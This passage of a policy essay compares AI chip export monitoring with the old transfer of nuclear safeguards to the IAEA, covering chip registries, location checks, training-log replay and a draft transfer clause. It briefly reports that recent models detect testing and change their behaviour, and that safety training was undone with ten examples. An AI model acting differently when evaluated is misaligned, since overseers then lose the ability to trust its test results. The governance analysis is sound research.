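BIS has published detailed duties for only one outside checker, an independent laboratory in the United States that must test the performance of chips for sale to China. The requirement dates from January 2026, when the bureau began considering some of these sales case by case instead of refusing them, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026). Pillsbury, a law firm, explains that the laboratory chooses its own sample from a batch and cannot be controlled by a company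 from China or another listed state. The laboratory can establish that a chip is no more powerful than the seller claims, but its work ends before the chip leaves the country. The rules also limit shipments to China and Macau to half of what the manufacturer ships for use in the United States, and they require the Chinese buyer to have physical security and screen its customers to keep unauthorised users off the chips.

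### Who would notice a breach

The evidence is scattered among people who each see part of the picture.

| What Washington wants to know | Main source of the duty | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips went to a buyer | Export rules and licences | Exporters and customs offices |
| Whether anyone moved or resold them | Rules on re-export and transfer | The owner, and export control officers if they visit |
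| Who rents the computing power | November 2026 rule | Data centre operators |
| Whether the site is secure | Licence conditions and the UAE's commitments | Operators and auditors |
| Who owns the buyer or the customer | July and November 2026 rules | The companies themselves |

An export control officer can compare chips' serial numbers with shipping papers, much as AEC inspectors did with fuel elements. If the officer can enter the building and check enough chips, this would reveal whether any are missing or substituted, but not who has used the rest.

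Cloud operators know far more, because their billing and usage records show which chips a customer rented, for how long and with what network connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a survey of 20 monitoring and enforcement methods, rates these records as ready to use now. But each operator sees only its own customers, and a company refused by one can split its work among several. An operator also loses a sale if it finds that a customer has a Chinese parent company. That gives it a reason not to look too hard, though the penalties for breaking export law give it a reason to check.

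Software can also help classify what customers are doing. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. False alarms can also outnumber correct detections when training runs are rare. If 20 of 1,000 jobs are training runs, and the classifier is wrong about 5 per cent of training runs and 5 per cent of other jobs, it will flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs.

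Power meters are even cruder. With cooling, 750 H100s draw about one megawatt, a thousandth of the planned Abu Dhabi site's first gigawatt, so a tenant could cross the November threshold without visibly changing the electricity bill. Meters are more useful for finding large undeclared data centres. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister plans to make data centres disclose both their chip imports and their power use, which would give the host government its own figures to compare.

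Auditors can test whether locks, access controls and customer checks work as the operator claims. G42 has gone further by promising safeguards within its computing systems. UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership* calls these a "gold-standard" framework. G42 designed the framework itself, so outsiders can rely on it only to the extent that a licence requires it or someone independent tests it.

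### Location checks and the chip itself

A chip could in principle report its own location. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists automatic location tracking among ten possible verification methods, but warns that such hardware has not yet been proven effective.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. With a server in Abu Dhabi, that would rule out China but not southern Iran. More servers, closer to the chip, would narrow the area. Even a perfect location check would miss remote use, because a chip rented to a remote user is still where it should be.

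Measuring what a chip has computed is further off. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Ansari considers them weak against a determined cheat because they were designed for finding faults and can be accessed through the chip's firmware. One proposal would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use fewer than 400 million transistors, only half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion, but nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, so even a start in 2026 would not bring broad coverage until the 2030s.

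The United States has moved faster on controlling remote access to AI chips than on verifying their location. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, and the November rule contains some similar controls. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location verification on exported chips. The July rule contains no such requirement, and Holland & Knight's list of the main changes in November does not include one.

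### Keeping chips from states

The monitoring is mainly meant to stop particular countries from using American computing power, and it places few limits on what approved users do with that power. Japan had to rule out any military use of its American nuclear supplies, but the UAE's armed forces are on the list of approved chip buyers.

The general American restrictions on certain end uses and users still apply to those on the UAE list. The November rule also makes one exception that depends entirely on use. Operators who file a report need no licence for computing power that listed companies use only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products or videos. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Checking the exception would require knowing what a customer's chips were doing, which is much harder than knowing who the customer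 was.

BIS justified the rule by citing the danger that advanced AI could help develop weapons of mass destruction or support cyber-espionage. But the data-centre control depends on the nationality of the company behind the work. An American developer could train a model of any size in Abu Dhabi without reporting the training run under the July rule.

The United States also does not want to keep all its chips from China, as the January policy shows. It is trying to win customers as well. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as wanting the whole world to run on American AI technology. Seaborg had welcomed reactor exports for much the same reason.

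### No counterpart to the clause of 1956

The July 2026 rule has no equivalent of the old promise to consult on international inspection, and no provision for consulting a third body about monitoring, assigning the work to one or sharing it with one. BIS's summary of aims at the start of the November rule includes no such provision, nor do the security commitments that Washington, Abu Dhabi and Riyadh have described in the statements quoted above. The Emirati and Saudi agreements themselves could contain one that neither side has mentioned.

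The nearest thing to international inspection is Al Otaiba's reference to "third-party validations". An outside auditor may be independent of the operator, but that does not give it authority over the US or UAE government. Researchers have proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but no such agency exists to take over the monitoring, just as the IAEA did not yet exist in 1956.

In the same statement, Al Otaiba cited the UAE's civil nuclear programme, with its "strict safeguards", as a precedent for cooperation on chips. The IAEA inspects that programme.

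## Whether AI monitoring could be handed over in the same way

When the IAEA took over inspections in Japan in 1963, the United States had detailed rights to transfer, and the agency had inspectors and published rules. It also helped, then or later, that the Soviet Union supported inspection, that recipients gained something, and that the United States opened some of its own reactors and could resume inspections itself. In 2026, only some of these conditions have even a rough counterpart in AI.

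### A body to take over the checks

Several researchers have proposed an IAEA for AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an International AI Agency that would both spread the benefits of the technology and guard against its misuse, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. It would grow in stages:

1. National AI safety institutes test the most capable models.
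2. The institutes build up their international network, whose founders include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU's AI Office.
3. Governments agree on safeguards at international AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor whether countries comply.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar a country from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified its AI regulation. Access to chips would be the inducement, as access to reactor fuel was in the 1960s. But in most of these stages the agency would check how well governments supervised their own companies, which is closer to auditing Euratom than to counting fuel rods in Japan. The agency could not take over a bilateral right to inspect a data centre until the fifth stage.

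*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide system that could halt any training run above a set amount of computing. It would use limits built into chips, a global chip registry and checks on customers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) focuses more on countries that have few chips of their own. Under its proposal, developers could publish their models for anyone to download, and a body similar to the IAEA would rely on chips that can produce signed evidence of what they are running.

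The nearest thing to such a body in 2026 is the network of safety institutes. They mainly test models, and the British institute does so by agreement with developers, with no legal power to require it. Belfield accepts that building the full set of institutions may take "years or decades". Even with the backing of a treaty, the IAEA took more than three years after it began work just to adopt its first inspection rules.

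Critics also doubt that a powerful agency would be desirable. Ansari reports warnings that large AI companies could capture whoever controls access to computing, and that oppressive governments could misuse a chip registry. Governments could instead set up a body for computing modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common rules against money laundering and review each other's compliance. They could do this without a formal treaty, but the body would have no inspectors, so the United States would have nobody to hand its inspection rights to.

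### Rules with a shared purpose

The IAEA could take over American safeguards because both systems checked for military use. But the United States monitors its chip exports mainly to keep chips from Chinese and certain other users, while most proposals for an international agency aim to prevent dangerous AI training by anyone.

The thresholds show how far apart these aims are. The American rule of November 2026 applies once a data centre provides barred companies with the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention a possible trigger of 10²⁰ operations per second for a whole cluster. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵, so the trigger equals about 100,000 chips, more than 130 times the American figure. A Chinese company renting 1,000 chips would concern Washington but fall far below the agency's threshold. If an American company trained on 200,000, it would exceed the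 agency's threshold without breaching the export rule.

An agency could instead inspect the models themselves, which would address the danger more directly. But recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to a model's internal weights and training records does not solve this. A reactor does not change its behaviour when it is inspected. The difficulty of testing models is a good reason to start with hardware, which inspectors can at least count.

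### Counting chips and counting operations

Chips are easier to count than plutonium. In a reprocessing plant, plutonium is dissolved in liquid, and operators have to estimate the amount from samples. A chip can carry a serial number. Suppose a data centre should hold 10,000 H100s but 100 have been stolen. If an inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that none of them is a stolen one is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 per cent.

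It is much harder to account for what the chips have done. Regulators usually measure training by the total number of arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and imposes extra duties on its developer. If H100s run at 40 per cent of their top speed, the time needed to reach that total is:

time in seconds = 10²⁵ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

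| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 8 years |
| 750 | About 13 months |
| 5,000 | About 2 months |
| 10,000 | About 29 days |
| 100,000 | About 3 days |

The 100 missing chips would therefore matter little on their own. But if the UAE imported 500,000 chips a year, as reports suggested it might, a loss of 1 per cent would be 5,000 chips. Even if they were no faster than H100s, they could reach the EU threshold in two months.

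In its early rules, the IAEA aimed to catch 200 grams of plutonium between inspections, a fortieth of the 8 kilograms that it later treated as enough for one bomb. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would perform a fortieth of 10²⁵ operations in about 17 hours. To match that margin, inspectors would have to account for the data centre's work more than once a day. Visits every few months, like those to the Yankee power station, could confirm that the chips were present, but inspectors would need continuous records to see how the operator had used them.

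The comparison also makes the AI threshold look more reliable than it is. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little. The EU chose 10²⁵ as a rough sign of risk, and researchers have already recommended raising it to 10²⁶. Ansari notes that the computing used for the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows 64-fold in three years, so a fixed threshold soon covers many models that are no longer unusual.

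### What technical checks could establish

The table sets out what five kinds of check could tell an agency. The last column follows Ansari's ratings.

| Check | What it could establish | What it would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection against a chip registry | Whether the listed chips are there | What they have computed | Inspection is possible now; a registry needs some development |
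| Timed location signal | Whether a chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server | Who is using it remotely | Software versions need some development |
| Operation counter on the chip | How much work the chip has done | Who the work was for, and whether it was dangerous | Needs research |
| Signed record of the program | Whether a chip ran a particular program | Work on chips that keep no such record | Needs research |
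| Replay of training logs | Whether a declared training run happened as described | Training that nobody declared | Needs research |

Location checks may be fairly cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that the system would need only several dozen trusted servers and would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Location checks are therefore a plausible early task for an agency, especially since a chip's location reveals little about its owner's business.

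Signed records rely on a sealed part of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the chip's owner cannot read. A developer could use this environment to prove that it had run a required safety test without showing anyone the model. But in April 2026, Ansari reported that the versions on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread across several chips, and large training runs use thousands.

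To make a replay possible, the developer saves copies of the model during training and records which data it used between one copy and the next. An inspector picks two consecutive copies, repeats the training from the first and checks that the result matches the second. Since the developer will not want to give its model to a foreign inspector, one proposal is for both sides to run this check on a neutral group of computers that they both trust. The method could expose a false account of a declared run, but it would not reveal a run on hidden chips, because the developer would keep no log of it.

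A government might also tamper with the chips. Ansari thinks a state laboratory could open and alter individual chips, but that doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive. An agency could therefore settle for chips that show when someone has tampered with them. Inspectors could check a sample for signs of tampering, much as they check seals in a nuclear plant.

A secret flaw introduced during design or manufacture is more worrying, because it would affect every chip in a production run. In the 1960s, AEC staff worried that the host country would interfere with the instruments. The supplier of AI chips would also build the meter into them, so China, and perhaps the Emirates, would have to trust a meter designed by an American company. Publishing the meter's design would help, but it would not prove that the factory had followed it.

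### How developers could get round the limits

Developers can already divide their work. The BLOOM language model took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. RAND, a research institute, found that a developer could in theory hide a run of that size as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. If the jobs went to different cloud companies that did not share records, none would see the whole run. Start-ups have also trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Ansari says it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced models.

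Another method, fine-tuning, avoids a large training run by adapting an existing model. It typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used in the original training, so 750 H100s could fine-tune a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in about four days. A company could also train a large model in a country without controls, keep it private and use its answers to train a smaller one below the threshold.

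Models that anyone can download are the hardest case. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The cost of using a system as good as GPT-3.5, a leading model of 2022, also fell more than 280-fold in under two years. Counting chips would not reveal someone altering a downloaded model on an ordinary computer. Nor can a supplier ask for a leaked model back, as it could with uranium.

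Some critics reject the whole approach because of these problems. According to Ansari, Hooker argues that the relationship between computing and risk is so uncertain that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail". Mueller argues that because AI computing is "just distributed computing", controlling it would mean controlling computers in general. Al Ramiah and colleagues answer part of Hooker's objection by proposing to lower the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computing. That would keep the threshold current, but each reduction would bring more ordinary users under inspection.

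Mueller's objection is weaker for the largest training runs. Belfield projected in 2024 that a leading run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the whole cluster planned in Abu Dhabi. Inspectors could hardly miss a site of that size. Belfield concedes that the case for an agency would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made such large sites unnecessary. Monitoring chips therefore looks useful for finding out who is building the most powerful new models, but much less useful for controlling what people do with older ones.

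### China as target and member

The closest counterpart to Soviet support is the dialogue between the United States and China. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. After they met in Washington in September, each government published its own wording, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages together. In both, the governments say they will exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither mentions chips or inspection.

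The talks had moved only a little further by late November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But no written statement included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

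This is closer to the exploratory Geneva talks of 1955 than to the Soviet vote of June 1963, which approved rules that inspectors could use. Even the incident channel would require both governments to first make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to tell each other about, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chris McGuire, a former American official, thinks September's results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

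The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China wants the United Nations to have a central role. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China has formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, according to Asia Times (2026), and these could become the basis of a rival organisation.

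Chip controls make cooperation harder still. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced its new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere of the AI talks, but this would leave chip monitoring out of the one forum where the two governments discuss AI safety.

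The Soviet Union could support the trilateral agreements because they restricted other countries. But current American chip rules are meant to exclude companies from certain named countries, including China. If an agency took over those rules unchanged, a Chinese board member would vote on whether an Emirati data centre had wrongly served a Chinese customer. China would have no reason to join on those terms, and the United States would not want China to see the evidence.

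China could belong to the agency if the agency's rules applied to everyone. The agency might check that chips were where their owners said and that operators had correctly reported every large customer, whatever its nationality. The United States would then use its own export law to decide which customers were unacceptable. The suppliers' talks in London in 1959 produced a similar division of labour. But China would be helping to run a system whose findings the United States could use against Chinese companies, so it would probably want something in return, such as easier access to chips.

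A shared fear of non-state actors might give China a better reason. Bessent said in May that the two governments wanted "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". If China came to worry about terrorists or criminals using American chips in third countries, inspections there would serve its interests, as inspections in West Germany had served the Soviet Union's. The United States and its allies could still form their own agency without China. Like Euratom, it might inspect competently but fail to convince outsiders that it was neutral.

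### American data centres and foreign buyers

Other countries would probably ask the United States to open its own data centres to inspection. They would have a good argument, because the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing-cluster performance and China has about 15 per cent, according to figures cited by Gomes. An agency that inspected only exported chips would miss most of the world's capacity.

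The United States has not yet offered a data centre for international inspection as it did the Yankee reactor. Yankee was much easier to offer because it sold electricity and its design was not very secret. A leading AI data centre may contain unreleased models worth billions of dollars, or do work for the armed forces. If Washington excluded sites important to national security, as President Johnson did in 1967, it could exclude the ones other governments most wanted inspected. It could start with a commercial site that rents chips to ordinary businesses. This would let inspectors practise, but would do little to reassure China.

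Buyers would mainly gain access to chips. Some might also prefer to show their customer records to an international agency rather than to American officials. Japan also wanted a single inspectorate to cover its several nuclear suppliers, but this would help buyers of AI chips less while most advanced chips are American designs. Chinese exports could make a single inspectorate more useful, but they would also give buyers a seller with easier terms. Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips, although he had an obvious interest in saying so.

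Gomes offers buyers and suppliers a stronger argument. He thinks restricting access without a supervised alternative drives users to smugglers and unmonitored services. In one case, American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. A country that accepted inspection in return for a reliable supply would have less reason to tolerate such smuggling. The number of countries might be manageable too. In a 2024 count, only 30 countries hosted public cloud centres with AI-capable chips, close to the 32 that had IAEA safeguards agreements in 1970.

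### A sketch of a transfer clause

Suppose the United States has a compute agreement with Norway that lets American officials inspect data centres and see who their large customers are. Suppose also that an international AI agency exists. A clause based on the agreements with Japan might say:

1. **Inventory.** The agency keeps a list of American-supplied chips in Norway by serial number and location. It also lists each data centre while it holds such chips, and each customer using more than an agreed amount of computing. Both governments receive the totals every three months, but the customers' names stay with the agency.
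2. **Notification.** The two governments jointly report each delivery within two weeks. Norway reports within three days if an operator moves or sells chips, or if a customer crosses the threshold. A chip goes on the list only when the agency confirms that it can monitor it.
3. **Suspension.** The United States suspends its own inspection and reporting rights over listed chips, to the extent that the agency is applying its checks. It keeps the right to refuse further exports.
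4. **Revival.** American rights revive at once if the agency removes a chip from the list, or reports that it has been unable to monitor it for fourteen days. Either government can end the arrangement on thirty days' notice.

The notice period is much shorter than the six months in the Japanese agreement. In six months, 10,000 H100s could complete about six training runs of 10²⁵ operations. The United States might want an even faster remedy, such as chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence. The IAEA never had the power to shut down a reactor remotely, and Ansari expects many states to find remote control of their chips unacceptable. Some researchers would therefore require several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked out a detailed design.

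The clause works reasonably well for the chips themselves. If 10,000 arrive on 1 March, the governments report them by 15 March, the agency adds them to its list, and inspectors can later check a random sample. American officials keep their rights until the chips are on the list, so there is no gap in inspection rights.

The arrangement starts to fail when a private cloud company runs the data centre. The company has not signed the agreement, so Norway must first pass a law requiring it to keep records and admit inspectors. That is possible, since a private company accepted inspectors at the Yankee nuclear plant. But the customer records may be on a server in another country, where Norwegian law does not apply. If the company is American, the United States may be able to demand the records under its own law even while its rights under the agreement are suspended, so accepting international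 inspectors might not end American access.

Unlike a uranium shipment, a customer's computing work can also be in several countries at once, and a cloud company can move it between them in minutes. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Norway and another 400 from the same cloud company in a country that has no agreement with the agency. If the sites pool their work, all 900 count under the November rule, which exceeds the American threshold. But the agency can see only the 500 in Norway, so it finds nothing to report.

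Even if Washington suspended its rights against Norway, American export rules would still bind exporters and operators directly. An exporter would still have to question the data centre about its customers. The data centre's operator would report to both the agency and its suppliers, and inspection would cost more than before. To avoid this, a transfer clause for AI would need a matching change in American export law, with BIS amending its rules so that exporters could rely on the agency's findings.

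Reviving American inspection rights would also come too late for some breaches. If the Chinese company had already trained a model and copied it to Shanghai, American inspectors could return to Norway and find every chip in place. The United States could punish the operator and stop further sales, but it could not recover the model.

### Whether to write a consultation clause now

The United States could still add a promise to consult, like the one in its nuclear agreements from 1956. Because of that promise, recipients knew that American inspection might be temporary, and both governments had an agreed starting point when the agency was ready. Adding an AI version would take little effort, and governments could do it as they renew their agreements.

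It would be more useful if it also made records compatible. Ansari recommends starting now on common standards for chip registries, customer checks and hardware security. If American, Emirati and Saudi auditors used the same serial-number lists and definitions of a large customer, a later agency could take over their files. There is some reason to hurry. The more advanced on-chip checks are unlikely to be widespread before the 2030s, and Ansari estimates that the concentration of chip manufacturing, which makes it possible to require these checks, could weaken by about 2032, or 2036 on a more hopeful view.

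A sceptic could reply that in 1956 governments were finishing the IAEA's Statute, and the United States wanted the agency to succeed. In 2026 no comparable negotiation is under way, and the American president opposes global regulation. A promise to consult about transferring inspection rights would also mean little if there are no rights to transfer, which may be the case here. The Emirati and Saudi arrangements, as far as they are public, include no clear right of inspection. Even a well-drafted promise can be slow to take effect, as the one on Tarapur was.

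These objections are convincing if the United States only adds a consultation clause to the current agreements. They are weaker if it first negotiates a clear right to inspect, sets out what records operators must keep, and requires talks on a transfer whenever an agreement comes up for renewal. The inspection right and the records would be useful to the United States even if no international agency were ever created.
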